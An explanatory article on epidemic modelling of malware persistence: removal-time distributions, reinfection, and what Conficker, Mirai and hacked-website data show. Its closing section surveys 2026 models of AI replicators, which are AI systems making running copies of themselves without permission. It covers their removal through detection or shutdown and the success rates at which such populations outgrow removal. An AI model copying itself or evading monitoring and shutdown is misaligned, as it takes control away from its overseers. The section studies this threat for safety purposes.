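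*Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, a guide for medical researchers, illustrates the second mechanism with an imaginary trial. Half of the untreated patients have a hazard of 0.5 per unit of time and half have a hazard of 0.1. No patient's hazard changes, but the hazard of the whole group starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.15 by time 5 and 0.11 by time 10. The treatment halves every patient's hazard. At the start, the treated group's hazard is therefore half that of the untreated group, but by time 5 it is 70%, because more of the high-risk patients are still alive in the treated group. The treatment seems to wear off although it works equally well throughout. This may partly explain why Vasek and Moore's notices to infected websites seemed to lose most of their effect after the first day, because the notices had already prompted the quickest owners to act.

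Counts of the remaining infected machines cannot separate the two mechanisms. Suppose removal rates differ between machines according to a gamma distribution with mean m and shape a, where a smaller a means wider variation. The share still infected after time t is

S(t) = (1 + mt/a)^(−a)

and the hazard of the whole group is m/(1 + mt/a). A population of identical machines, each with exactly this falling hazard, would produce the same curve, and counting more machines would not help. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* adds that for many other starting distributions, the rates of the survivors also come to follow a gamma distribution. The tail is therefore a poor guide to the original mix.

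Machines very likely differ in how quickly they are cleaned. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* reports that even genetically identical laboratory animals in controlled conditions age in distinct ways, and computers with different owners have far less in common. Each machine's removal hazard could also fall the longer it stays infected. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same machines through several infections and see whether the same ones are slow to be cleaned each time. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* recommends long records of single individuals for the same reason.

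*Quantification of deviations from rationality with heavy-tails in human dynamics* (Maillart, Sornette and colleagues, 2010) used Google's logs to measure how quickly people abandoned 44 outdated browser versions after a prompt to update. The share of people still using one version of Firefox fell roughly as t^(−0.5), while the share using another Firefox version fell exponentially. For Safari 2, the share fell as slowly as t^(−0.3), with signs of a plateau of people who would never update.

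The queueing model combines falling hazards with differences among users. Each user has a queue of tasks and does the most important first. If tasks arrive exactly as fast as the user can finish them, the waiting time for an unimportant task has a t^(−0.5) tail, even if all users are identical. Users with time to spare finish everything, while overloaded users never reach some tasks, and mixtures of these users produce the other curves. The model fits well, but the split between the two mechanisms is inferred from the model rather than measured in the logs, because the data are totals for each version.

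If removal slows because owners forget, a reminder may restore the original hazard, but reminders will do little if the remaining machines have no attentive owner.

### Five kinds of distribution

The hazard is the easiest way to tell the common distributions apart. In the table, b sets the time scale and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Distribution | Share still infected, S(t) | Hazard | Mean infected time |
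|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−γt) | Constant | 1/γ |
| Weibull with shape k below 1 | e^(−(t/b)^k) | Falls towards zero | b × Γ(1 + 1/k) |
| Lognormal | Logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ | Rises at first, then falls towards zero | median × e^(σ²/2) |
| Power law | (1 + t/b)^(−α) | α/(b + t) | b/(α − 1), or infinite if α is 1 or less |
| Mixture of exponentials | p₁e^(−γ₁t) + p₂e^(−γ₂t) + … | Falls from the average rate to the slowest group's rate | p₁/γ₁ + p₂/γ₂ + … |

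A Weibull distribution with a shape parameter above 1 has a rising hazard, which suits devices that wear out with age. In a mixture of groups with different removal rates, a group with a rate of zero produces a plateau, and the Heartbleed counts nearly levelled off after the first month. Once the fast groups are gone, a mixture declines at a constant rate, much as Conficker did.

Several of these distributions can fit the same data and still imply very different means. Cyentia's figures for application flaws are a good test.

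| Distribution | 25% closed by day | 50% closed by day | 75% closed by day | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cyentia's data) | 21 | 121 | 472 | Unknown |
| Two groups (37% with a mean of 22 days, 63% with a mean of 509) | 21 | 121 | 472 | 330 days |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 21 | 121 | 484 | 500 days |
| Lognormal, σ = 2.3 | 22 | 106 | 504 | 1,500 days |
| Power law, α = 0.65 | 35 | 121 | 472 | Infinite |

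The power law fits worst, but its errors are at the fast end, where they have almost no effect on the mean. The means differ because each distribution implies different closing times for the last quarter of the flaws, and the three data points don't show when developers closed those. Tracking the slowest flaws for longer would narrow the range of means much more than adding flaws to the sample.

Mixtures of exponentials are the most convenient choice for an epidemic model. Each group has a constant removal rate, so a modeller can split the compartment I into two or three groups and keep the rest of the equations. Power laws and Weibull curves with a shape parameter below 1 are mixtures of many constant rates, so a few groups can approximate them over the period of the data. Beyond that period, a modeller who uses only a few groups is assuming an exponential tail that nobody has observed.

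### The threshold and the speed of growth

Suppose that an infected machine infects β others per unit of time for as long as it is infected, and that nearly all other machines are susceptible. The chance that it is still infected at age t is S(t), so during a short interval dt at that age it infects βS(t)dt others on average. Adding up all ages gives

R0 = β∫S(t)dt = β × mean infected time

because the area under any survival curve is the mean. The whole tail counts, however late it comes.

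The growth rate r follows from a similar sum. New infections today come from machines that caught the malware at every earlier date and still have it. If the number of new infections grows as e^(rt), machines infected a time t ago are fewer by a factor of e^(−rt), so

β∫e^(−rt)S(t)dt = 1

With a constant removal rate, the integral is 1/(r + γ), which gives r = β − γ. For any removal curve, the factor e^(−rt) shrinks the contribution of the tail, so an infection that has lasted ten doubling times counts for about a thousandth as much as a new one. The speed of spread therefore depends mostly on the early part of the curve, even though whether malware can spread at all depends on the tail. Neither formula depends on why the curve flattens.

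*Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* credits Wallinga and Lipsitch with a more general form of the second equation. This form uses the generation interval, the time between a machine's infection and the infections it causes. As *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains, a reproduction number describes growth per generation, so finding the speed of growth also requires measuring how long a generation takes.

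### An example with a slow minority

Suppose 90% of machines stay infected for a mean of 10 days and 10% for a mean of 1,000 days, with a constant removal rate in each group, and β is 0.05 per day. The survival curve is

S(t) = 0.9e^(−0.1t) + 0.1e^(−0.001t)

The median infected time is 8.1 days and the mean is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 days. R0 is therefore 0.05 × 109, or about 5.5. The slow tenth of the machines causes 92% of the infections. The growth rate solves

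0.045/(r + 0.1) + 0.005/(r + 0.001) = 1

which gives r = 0.0076 per day, a doubling time of 91 days.

No constant removal rate gives both the correct R0 and the correct doubling time. Fitting the rate to the median removal time gives γ = 0.086 per day and an R0 of about 0.6, so the model wrongly predicts that the malware dies out. Fitting it to the mean gives the correct R0 but a doubling time of 17 days, less than a fifth of the true value.

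| Removal times | Mean | R0 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two groups above | 109 days | 5.5 | 91 days |
| Constant rate fitted to the median | 12 days | 0.6 | None (dies out) |
| Constant rate fitted to the mean | 109 days | 5.5 | 17 days |
| Slow group's mean raised to 10,000 days | 1,009 days | 50 | 82 days |
| Slow group never cleaned | Infinite | Infinite | 81 days |
| Fast group's mean raised to 20 days | 118 days | 5.9 | 46 days |

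Cutting the slow group's removal rate to a tenth multiplies R0 by nine but shortens the doubling time by only nine days. Halving the fast group's removal rate also halves the doubling time, with hardly any change in R0.

Early counts would also mislead an observer, because the malware would appear to be dying out for the first six weeks. If 1,000 machines catch the malware on the same day, 900 of them are fast machines, whose owners clean them faster than new infections arrive. The total falls to about 445 by day 45 and does not return to 1,000 until day 168.

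*Validity of Markovian modeling for transient memory-dependent epidemic dynamics* (2023) suggests comparing the mean generation time with the mean removal time to check whether a constant rate is good enough. If the two are equal, a constant-rate model should grow at about the same speed as a model with the actual removal times and the same R0. With constant infectiousness, the mean generation time is E[T²]/(2E[T]), which is half the mean total duration of the infections present in a snapshot. In the example, the mean generation time is 918 days and the mean removal time is 109 days.

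These results assume that both groups are equally infectious and that each newly infected machine has a one in ten chance of being slow, whichever machine infected it. If that chance were two in ten, because malware reached slow machines disproportionately often, R0 would be 10.4. If slow machines infected only each other, R0 would be 50 among them and 0.5 among the rest, and infections in the slow group would double every 14 days. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* gives a version of the growth equation that allows for such contact patterns. Slow machines may also be less infectious, for example because their owners rarely switch them on, which would lower R0.

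Averaging the two groups' removal rates is also a mistake, because the fast machines' high rates dominate the average. Here the average is 0.0901 per day, which gives an R0 of 0.55. Ferraz de Arruda, Petri and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the distribution of recovery rates on disease spreading*, simulated an SIS model on networks where each node has its own lasting recovery rate. They held the average rate fixed and varied the spread around it. As the spread widened, less infectious diseases could persist, and calculations based on the average rate overestimated the threshold for persistence.

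### When each machine has few contacts

A slow machine in the example infects 50 others on average, which is possible only if it can reach at least that many. Taitelbaum and Assaf (2026), in *Extreme outbreaks in non-Markovian epidemics on complex networks*, studied an SIR model in which a machine can infect each of its neighbours at most once. Their key quantity is transmissibility, the chance that an infected machine infects a given neighbour before it recovers. For the same mean infected time, more variable recovery times lower this chance, because a machine that stays infected for very long spends most of that time connected to neighbours that already have the malware.

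The effect on the two-group example can be large. Suppose each machine has ten neighbours and infects each at a rate of 0.005 per day, keeping the total at 0.05. A fast machine then has a 4.8% chance (0.005/0.105) of infecting a given neighbour, and a slow one has an 83% chance. The average is 12.6%. The first infected machine therefore infects 1.26 others on average, and later ones infect 1.14, because one of their ten neighbours is the machine that infected them. With 1,000 neighbours and the same total rate, each machine infects an average of 5.2 others, close to the original R0.

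The simple formula therefore suits a worm that scans the whole internet. A long tail matters less for malware that travels between a few email contacts or along a small office network. But even when each machine has only ten neighbours, the malware can still spread, while a model with a constant removal rate fitted to the median predicts that it cannot. Taitelbaum and Assaf found that variation in recovery times had a sizeable effect only when their distribution was much wider than an exponential one, and that variation in infection times mattered more.

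### Long-lived viruses without slow cleanup

Malware can persist for years even if owners remove each infection quickly. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) analysed reports of 814 viruses between February 1996 and March 2000. Most strains disappeared within two months. The number of surviving strains then declined exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for boot viruses and macro viruses (which infect documents) and six to nine months for file viruses. Antivirus software could usually detect a new virus within days or weeks of the first report.

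These are lifetimes of strains across the whole population of computers, so using 1/(14 months) as γ would be wrong. They are also probably too short, because the study included only strains that both appeared and vanished within its four years.

To explain them, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated an SIS model on scale-free networks, in which a few machines have very many connections. Every machine had the same constant cure rate. As the network grows, the threshold falls to zero, so even a virus that spreads very slowly can survive at a low level through the best-connected machines. Simulations by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that the threshold returns if machines recover at a rate proportional to their number of connections. The largest websites patched Heartbleed first, so the assumption that hubs recover at the same rate as other machines is doubtful.

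Malware may also persist because some infections are delayed. *Impact of non-Poisson activity patterns on spreading processes* (Vazquez, Rácz and colleagues, 2007) examined email worms, which infect users who open an infected message. The time between one user's emails followed a power law with an exponential cutoff. At a university, the mean gap was less than a day, but the cutoff was at 25 days. At a commercial provider with 1.7 million users, the mean was 4.9 days and the cutoff about nine months. A model that assumes a constant emailing rate based on these means predicts that new infections fade within days. Using the measured gaps, the team predicted a decay time of nine months for real worms. Reports of six worms, including Melissa and LoveLetter, declined with decay times of 11 to 14 months.

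Their model includes no removal. The worm declines because it runs out of new users to infect, and the last of these take months to open their email. A slow decline in reports is therefore weak evidence for a heavy tail in removal times, since well-connected machines or late infections could also cause it.

Van Mieghem and van de Bovenkamp (2013), in *Non-Markovian Infection Spread Dramatically Alters the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Threshold in Networks*, also varied infection times and kept the cure rate constant. They gave the time between infection attempts a Weibull distribution with a fixed mean. On a square grid, the threshold for the ratio of infection rate to cure rate was 0.11 with a shape parameter of 0.5, 0.41 with exponential times and 0.56 with a shape parameter of 1.5. With a shape parameter of 0.5, many attempts get through in quick succession before the machine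 recovers. The timing of infection attempts alone changed the threshold fivefold, but this does not show what variation in removal times would do.

### What non-exponential removal does in theory

Cator, van de Bovenkamp and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times*, allowed both infection and cure times to follow general distributions. They found that spread depends on the average number of times an infected machine tries to infect a given neighbour before it recovers. If attempts come at a constant rate, this number is the rate times the mean infected time, whatever the distribution of infected times. The result assumes that the mean is finite and that the states of neighbouring machines are roughly independent.

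The steady-state balance that gave the number of live phishing sites also shows that, in a well-mixed population, a share 1 − 1/R0 is infected, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Large deviations in non-Markovian stochastic epidemics* (2025) instead reports that, in an SIS model with an R0 of 1.5, wider variation in recovery times sharply reduces the infected share because the typical time between recoveries gets shorter. That cannot happen if each machine's recovery time is measured from its own infection and is independent of the others, so the paper probably times recoveries differently. Cleanup data record how long each infection lasted, so the steady-state balance is the safer guide for them.

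On a sparse network, using only the mean removal time gives an approximation. Starnini, Gleeson and Boguñá (2017), in *Equivalence between non-Markovian and Markovian dynamics in epidemic spreading processes*, showed that a single effective rate can replace irregular infection times in an SIS model, but not irregular recovery times. An infected machine with only one neighbour must have caught the malware from that neighbour, so the neighbour's infection is older. If the recovery rate changes with the age of an infection, the neighbour's older infection gives it a different chance of recovering soon, which a fixed rate can't represent.

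Recent work has focused on more general equations. *SIS Epidemic Modelling on Homogeneous Networked System* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) derives SIS equations for any distribution of recovery times, on networks where all machines have similar numbers of connections. *Fractional derivative in continuous-time Markov processes and applications to epidemics in networks* (D'Alessandro and Van Mieghem, 2025) replaces the ordinary time derivative with a fractional one, which builds power-law waiting times into the equations. But infection and cure times depend on each other in this second model, so a modeller can't simply insert a measured cleanup curve.

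### When an infinite mean removes the threshold

If S(t) falls as t^(−α) with α at or below 1, the area under the curve is infinite. In a well-mixed population, R0 is then infinite for any β above zero, so slowing the malware's spread can't guarantee that it dies out. The browser data had exponents between 0.3 and 0.9, which would put them in this range if the decline continued forever.

On a network the result is less obvious, because each machine has a limited number of neighbours. *Contact process under renewals I* (Fontes, Marchetti and colleagues, 2018) proves that the threshold is still zero on an infinite grid. In its model, each machine is cleaned at random moments, whether or not it is infected, and the gaps between cleanups have a power-law tail with an exponent below 1. At any infection rate above zero, malware that starts on one machine has some chance of surviving forever by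 reaching machines with longer and longer gaps.

Conversely, *Contact process under renewals II* (2018) showed that a threshold exists if the gaps have a finite variance. Fontes, Mountford and colleagues (2021), in *Renewal Contact Processes*, weakened this requirement to slightly more than a finite mean, and left open whether a finite mean is always enough. These theorems do not apply exactly when the time to cleanup is counted from infection. In their model, malware that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap, just as a snapshot contains too many long infections.

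In an ordinary SIS model with constant rates, malware on a finite network always dies out eventually. Fontes, Gomes and Sanchis (2019), in *Contact Process under heavy-tailed renewals on finite graphs*, proved that when α is between 0.5 and 1, malware can survive forever if the network has enough machines. With α at 0.9, it always dies out on a connected network of nine or fewer machines, but can survive forever on one of 11 or more, at any infection rate. The theorem does not cover networks of exactly ten.

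### Whether a tail can really be unbounded

All computers eventually go out of use. If owners retire machines at a constant rate μ, the survival curve becomes S(t)e^(−μt), the mean infected time cannot exceed 1/μ, and R0 cannot exceed β/μ. A threshold therefore exists unless the infection outlives the hardware, for example when an owner restores an infected backup onto a new computer.

That threshold can still be very low. If removal times follow a power law with α at 0.5 and a median of 10 days, and machines last six years on average, the mean infected time is about 145 days. Malware can then spread if each infected machine infects more than one other every 145 days. A constant removal rate fitted to the same median would put the threshold at one every 14 days. Retirement makes the mean finite, but its value depends heavily on the assumed device lifetime, rising to 208 days if machines last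 12 years.

The length of a study also affects how a tail looks. Vazquez and colleagues found that the apparent cutoff in email gaps moved outwards as they used longer records, because a gap close to the length of the record rarely fits inside it. A cutoff remained after they corrected for this. A study can also be too short to show a real cutoff. For example, a browser study of just over three years can't distinguish a tail that continues forever from one that ends after ten years.

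The distant tail hardly affects a forecast of a year or two, as in the example, where the doubling times were 91 and 81 days. For the threshold, it is best to calculate two means from the same data, one assuming that every remaining infection ended on the last day of the study and the other assuming that each lasts until the device is retired. In Çetin and colleagues' group that received no notices, 26% of customers were still infected with Mirai after 14 days. The mean is about six days under the first assumption and about 575 days under the second, with a six-year device life, so two weeks of data leave R0 uncertain by a factor of nearly 100.

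## Choosing between models with and without reinfection

Some of the customers who still had Mirai after 14 days had probably removed it and caught it again. A model can treat this as one long infection or as two short ones. The right choice depends on whether cleanup also fixes the flaw, weak password or open connection that let the malware in. If it does, the machine becomes immune and the SIR model applies; otherwise, the machine is susceptible again and the SIS model applies. Many real cases lie in between, because only some owners fix the weakness, or because the protection is incomplete or temporary.

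### The steady level without immunity

In the SIS model every machine is either susceptible or infected, so S = N − I and one equation is enough:

dI/dt = β(N − I)I/N − γI

The number of infected machines stops changing when new infections balance cleanups. Setting the right-hand side to zero and dividing by I gives β(N − I)/N = γ, so the steady level is

I* = N(1 − γ/β)

If β is below γ, this is negative and the malware dies out instead. The equation can also be written as

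dI/dt = (β − γ)I(1 − I/I*)

which is logistic growth, the curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted to the rise of Conficker.

Suppose N is a million machines, β is 0.3 per week and γ is 0.1 per week, so that infections last ten weeks on average and R0 is 3. In the SIS model, the number infected settles at 667,000. Owners then clean 67,000 machines a week, and the malware infects the same number. Each machine is infected for an average of ten weeks, then clean for an average of five, and then infected again. In the SIR model with the same rates, the number infected climbs to about 300,000 and then falls to zero. By then, 940,000 machines have been infected once each.

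Both outbreaks initially grow at 0.2 per week, because reinfection is rare while the malware is rare. When 1% of machines are infected, a newly cleaned machine catches the malware again at a rate of 0.003 per week, or about once every six years.

### When one cleanup in five also patches

Let p be the share of cleanups that also close the hole. The equations become

dS/dt = −βSI/N + (1 − p)γI

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

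dR/dt = pγI

The second equation does not contain p, so R0 is 3 at the start whether owners patch after every cleanup or never. The two cases differ only later, as the table shows for a million machines.

| | Every cleanup patches (SIR) | One in five patches | None patches (SIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 0.2 per week | 0.2 per week | 0.2 per week |
| Highest number infected | 300,000 | 507,000 | 667,000 |
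| Half-life late in the decline | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | No decline |
| Total infections | 940,000 | 3.7 million | 67,000 a week, without end |
| Machines never patched | 60,000 | 267,000 | All |

In the middle case, a machine leaves the cycle only when its owner patches it, which takes an average of five infections (1/p). If each reinfection is immediate, the machine is infected for an average of 50 weeks, although records that list each infection separately show a mean length of ten weeks. Late in the outbreak, the number of infected machines declines at a rate of pγ, or 0.02 per week, which is a fifth of the rate at which owners clean machines.

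Immediate reinfection raises R0 if its source is on the machine itself or close by. A hidden copy or an infected backup can reinfect the machine even when hardly any others have the malware. The machine then keeps infecting others for 50 weeks, so R0 is 0.3 × 50 = 15 instead of 3. A modeller should treat such a relapse as a failed cleanup, use a removal rate of 0.02 per week, and reserve the return to the susceptible group for machines reinfected from elsewhere.

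### Protection that lapses or leaves a route open

A patched machine can become vulnerable again, for example when someone restores an old backup or resets a router to its factory password. The SIRS model represents this by moving machines from the removed group back to the susceptible group at a rate ω (omega). If every cleanup patches, the steady level is

I* = N(1 − γ/β) × ω/(ω + γ)

*Modelling, Analysis, Observability and Identifiability of Epidemic Dynamics with Reinfections* (Fang and Bliman, 2022) derives a more general formula that also allows for births, deaths and a delay before an infected individual becomes infectious. In the example, the malware persists at a steady level of 61,000 machines if protection lasts 100 weeks on average, and 333,000 if it lasts ten weeks.

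A patch gives partial protection if it closes one route of infection and leaves others open. Suppose malware infects patched machines at q times the rate of unpatched ones, with q between 0 and 1. Once every machine has a patch, the outbreak follows the SIS model with qβ in place of β, so the malware persists if qR0 is above 1.

The Conficker worm, for example, could infect computers that had already been patched. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report*, analysed three weeks of Conficker reports from computers running Microsoft's security software. Only 20% of incidents involved the flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2008. In 60%, the worm had used a logged-in user's credentials or guessed a weak password, which the patch does not prevent. Most of the rest were infections that predated the security software.

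The patch also mattered more on home computers than on company computers. Among computers with Windows XP, the flaw accounted for 51% of blocked attempts on home computers but only 12% on company computers. If these shares measure risk, q is 0.49 at home and 0.88 at work. With an R0 of 3, each infected machine would still infect 1.5 others in a fully patched home population and 2.6 in a fully patched company. The shares are only a rough guide to q, because one infected machine can make many attempts.

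### How Conficker and Mirai return

Several of Conficker's ways of returning are closer to relapse than to a fresh infection. After a successful password attack, the worm creates a scheduled task that tries to reinfect the same computer at regular intervals. Batchelder and colleagues also describe infected PCs that connect to a server's shared folders and put the worm back after the server's antivirus software has removed it. The original source was often a computer in the company's backup system, where security was laxer, and infected files kept returning from it to clean servers. They give no reinfection rates, so these cases show how Conficker persisted inside companies but not how often a cleanup failed.

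Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai in a laboratory, cleared them with a reboot and timed how long the malware took to return. They repeated the measurement three times for each device.

| Device | Mean time to reinfection |
|---|---|
| Router | 2 minutes |
| Satellite TV receiver | 6 minutes |
| Three network storage units | 15, 38 and 47 minutes |
| Printer | 19 minutes |
| Camera | None within 48 hours |

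One camera escaped infection because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed attempt, which defeated Mirai's password guessing. The other six devices were infected after 21 minutes on average. If their owners rebooted them every night, they would be clean about 1.5% of the time. These results clearly favour an SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model, in which cleaned devices can be reinfected, or a model that treats repeated infections as a single long one.

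The same team's field data, by contrast, suggest that reinfection is rare. Of 97 customers whom the internet provider had quarantined, only five appeared in the infection data again during a later five-month period. At a constant rate, that is one reinfection per customer every eight years. Quarantined customers may have avoided reinfection by unplugging the device or resetting the router in a way that closed its open connections. But most infections in the control group also did not return for at least three weeks after the 14-day trial, although nobody had notified those customers. The researchers considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

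Part of the gap comes from how the researchers defined reinfection. The five-month watch began after a 35-day tracking period, in which they counted every new sighting as the old infection continuing. This excluded rapid reinfections, the kind they saw in the laboratory. The low figure suggests that customers who stayed clean for several weeks had somehow removed the vulnerability, but it doesn't show what share of all cleanups removed it. For a model of this provider's customers, it seems best to count infections separated by short intervals as one and then assume immunity.

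### Hacked websites compromised again

Samples for websites are much larger than those for Mirai. Li reports on 760,935 hijackings that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Google's Safe Browsing system looked for sites that attack visitors' computers, and its Search Quality system looked for scams and hidden redirects. Both checked that a site was clean before removing its warning, which made it possible to measure how often cleaned sites were hijacked again.

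Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evil Searching* summarises Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton's earlier study of hacked machines that hosted phishing pages. They counted a second compromise only if it came at least a week after the first. In 83% of those cases the new page was in a different directory, which suggests that another attacker had broken in separately.

| Sites | Compromised again within about a month | Within six months |
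|---|---|---|
| Google Search Quality | 22.3% | Not given |
| Google Safe Browsing | 6.0% | Not given |
| Phishing hosts | 10% | 20% |
| Phishing hosts that attackers found by web search | 20% | Nearly 50% |

Across both Google systems the figure was 12%. All these shares omit the fastest reinfections, because Google's data required a gap of at least a day. Safe Browsing also rechecked flagged sites only every 14 days unless the owner asked for a review, so a site that was briefly clean between checks would count as continuously infected.

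Sites were most likely to be hijacked again soon after cleanup. Of the Search Quality sites that attackers hijacked again within 30 days, more than 20% were hijacked on the first day and 85% within 15 days. About 19% of all cleaned sites were therefore hijacked again in the first 15 days, but only 4% of the remaining sites in the next 15. The phishing hosts show the same pattern over a longer period. Attackers compromised 10% of them again within four weeks and a fifth within six months, whereas at a constant rate half would have been compromised again within six months.

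A mixture of sites would produce this pattern. Some owners delete the visible damage but leave a backdoor, an old password or outdated software, and attackers soon return, while other owners fix these weaknesses and their sites stay safe. The correlation between the length of the first infection and reinfection was only 0.07, so haste does not seem to be the reason for incomplete cleanup.

An SIS model also assumes that owners take the same time to remove each infection. Among sites hijacked several times, 53% tended to take longer each time, typically by about ten days, and 36% tended to get faster, typically by five days. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the owners had changed or because later infections were harder or easier to remove.

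Hacked websites also differ from worm-infected computers in that they do not usually infect each other. Attackers find them, sometimes by searching for a particular vulnerable program or for tools that an earlier attacker left behind. If attackers break into each vulnerable site at a rate a, and cleaned sites stay vulnerable, the infected share settles at a/(a + γ), where γ is the cleanup rate, and there is no threshold below which hijacking dies out.

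PCs show a similar concentration of repeat infections. Of the computers that Microsoft's removal tool cleaned in March 2006, it had cleaned about 150,000, or 20%, before. Microsoft emphasised the 80% it was cleaning for the first time and described malware as migratory. However, the tool had previously cleaned only about 5.1 million of at least 270 million computers. If both groups ran the tool equally often, a previously cleaned computer was about 13 times as likely to need cleaning as one the tool had never cleaned. The second infection may have been different malware. Even so, a plain SIS model would miss this difference, because it gives a cleaned machine the same risk as any other susceptible one.

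### Why a fitted curve does not settle the choice

Asghari and colleagues found that the basic SIR model fitted the Conficker data reasonably well, even though it rules out reinfection and they knew that companies were struggling with it. The equations for the middle case explain how this can happen. Define

S′ = S − (1 − p)γN/β

Substituting S′ into those equations gives

dS′/dt = −βS′I/N

dI/dt = βS′I/N − pγI

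These are the SIR equations with a removal rate of pγ. An outbreak with reinfection therefore produces exactly the same curve as an outbreak without reinfection that has a smaller vulnerable population and slower cleanup.

In the example, two models give the same number of infected machines at every moment: one with a million vulnerable machines, a γ of 0.1 and patching in one of every five cleanups, and one with 733,000 vulnerable machines, a γ of 0.02 and no reinfection. An observer with a perfect weekly count of infected machines could not tell the two apart without also knowing how many machines were vulnerable at the start.

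The two versions predict different effects from faster cleanup. If owners cleaned three times as fast, R0 would fall to 1 in the version with reinfection, and the outbreak would not take off. In the version without reinfection, infections would still grow at 0.16 per week.

Conficker's median decline of 0.009 per week is ambiguous in the same way. Infections could have lasted 111 weeks on average, with every cleanup closing the security hole, or 11 weeks on average, with one cleanup in ten closing it.

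Even within the SIR model, different parameter values fitted some countries' data equally well. Asghari and colleagues point out that this barely affects forecasts but makes it impossible to compare countries by their parameters. The forecasts are reliable only if nobody changes how machines are cleaned or patched. They also doubt that rates could stay constant for six years, whereas the early worm models covered only a few weeks.

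Incomplete detection makes the problem worse. In *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models*, Kubik, Ivorra and colleagues (2025) prove that if observers see an unknown fraction of infections, they cannot recover both the parameters and the starting state of an SIR model. For example, a scan might detect a tenth of infections on a network where every machine starts out vulnerable. The counts would be the same if the scan detected a fifth of infections, half the machines started out immune, and β were twice as high. The removal rate is the same in both cases, but R0 is twice as high in the second.

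Surprisingly, counts of detected infections are enough to recover every unknown in the more complicated SIRS model. In SIRS, immune machines gradually become susceptible again, so their number affects the curve. Kubik and colleagues propose using this difference to tell SIR from SIRS early in an epidemic. The proof assumes error-free data and a constant detected fraction. Conficker's counts had outages, and the share of bots visible in any hour may have drifted, so the method would be hard to apply to them.

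*On parameter identifiability in network-based epidemic models* (2022) shows that in network models, quite different combinations of infection rate and number of neighbours can give almost the same early growth and final size. With noisy data, modellers may not be able to tell malware that spreads quickly to a few neighbours from malware that spreads slowly to many.

### Records that would settle it

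Machine identifiers would help most, because they distinguish first infections from repeats. Fang and Bliman prove that the number of current infections and the number of current first infections are together enough to recover the parameters of a simple SIS model, but that neither is enough alone. In the example, the version with reinfection has 3.7 million infections spread over a million machines, while the version without it has 733,000, all of them first infections. If machines also retire after six years on average, only about one infection in 21 is a first infection once a pure SIS outbreak levels off.

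A researcher could measure p directly by testing each machine on the day its infection ends, to see whether it still has the flaw or accepts the old password. Repeating the test when an infection returns would show whether protection had lapsed or the malware had used another route.

The time until a machine's next infection helps identify the source of that infection. If machines catch the malware from the wider population, this time should lengthen as infections become rarer. In the example, it averages five weeks at the SIS steady level and more than six years when 1% of machines are infected. If it stays at a few hours instead, that suggests a relapse or a nearby source. The analysis should also include machines that are never infected again, as censored records.

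The existing records measure reinfection imperfectly. Çetin and colleagues could identify customers but not always their devices, so a new infection on a customer's camera could look like the return of an earlier one on their router. Microsoft's tool could identify individual computers, but it generally ran once a month, so it could not show how soon after a cleanup the malware had returned.

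## What models of AI replicators assume about removal

An AI replicator is an AI system that sets up new running copies of itself, which can do the same. Several papers from 2026 model populations of such systems, or unsafe behaviour that spreads between AI agents. Each model includes some form of removal, but none estimates removal from data on replicators that people have shut down.

The models also differ in what they count as removal. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) subtracts a running AI system from the population when it exhausts its computing budget, loses access to its computer, or is detected or shut down. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) considers copies made without permission, which monitoring may remove before they copy themselves again. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as recovered when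 it abandons an unsafe plan, or when someone isolates or resets it. In *dynamical models of ai governability*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, developers remove a known kind of misbehaviour by fixing it in the AI models they train and run.

| Model | Symbol for removal | Value | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawley and Tanaka | μ, the share of systems lost per attempt | Only a ratio, μ/κ = 0.20 | Chosen for illustration |
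| Cadotte | None of its own; part of b, the successors per copy | Any b below 1 | Assumed |
| Wu and colleagues | γ | None | Not measured |
| EleutherAI | ρ, the rate of fixing known misbehaviour | 1.27 | Estimated from audits of AI models |

(EleutherAI's ρ is not the patching rate, and Crawley and Tanaka's μ covers every kind of loss, not just the retirement of old machines.)

### Growth when each agent works alone

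Crawley and Tanaka call each member of the population a unit, meaning a running AI system that can help add others, either by starting new ones or by recruiting systems already running. Copying a model's files to another computer doesn't add a unit until the copy is running and can help add others. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system.

If each of N units makes its own attempts to add more, the population changes according to

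τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here τ (tau) is the average length of an attempt, q is the chance that it succeeds, and κ (kappa) is the average number of units a success adds. The population loses a share μ (mu) of its existing units in time τ. In the epidemic equations, the transmission rate β is κq/τ and the removal rate γ is μ/τ, so R0, which is β/γ, equals κq/μ.

The population grows if q is above the critical success probability, μ/κ. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, more than 20% of attempts have to succeed. With a success rate of 10%, the population initially shrinks by about a tenth per interval, and with 30% it grows by about a tenth. The starting size doesn't affect whether the population grows, because doubling N doubles both the additions and the losses.

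The equation has no counterpart to the factor S/N, which slows the spread of malware as susceptible machines run out. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computers, credentials and recruitable systems stay plentiful, and they suggest letting κ depend on N where that assumption fails. As long as it holds, only removal limits population growth in the model.

### The threshold when agents collaborate

In the second version of the model, all units work together on one attempt per interval. If it succeeds, it adds κN units, as it would if a shared discovery let every unit set up more. The equation becomes

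τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

where p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N units succeeds.

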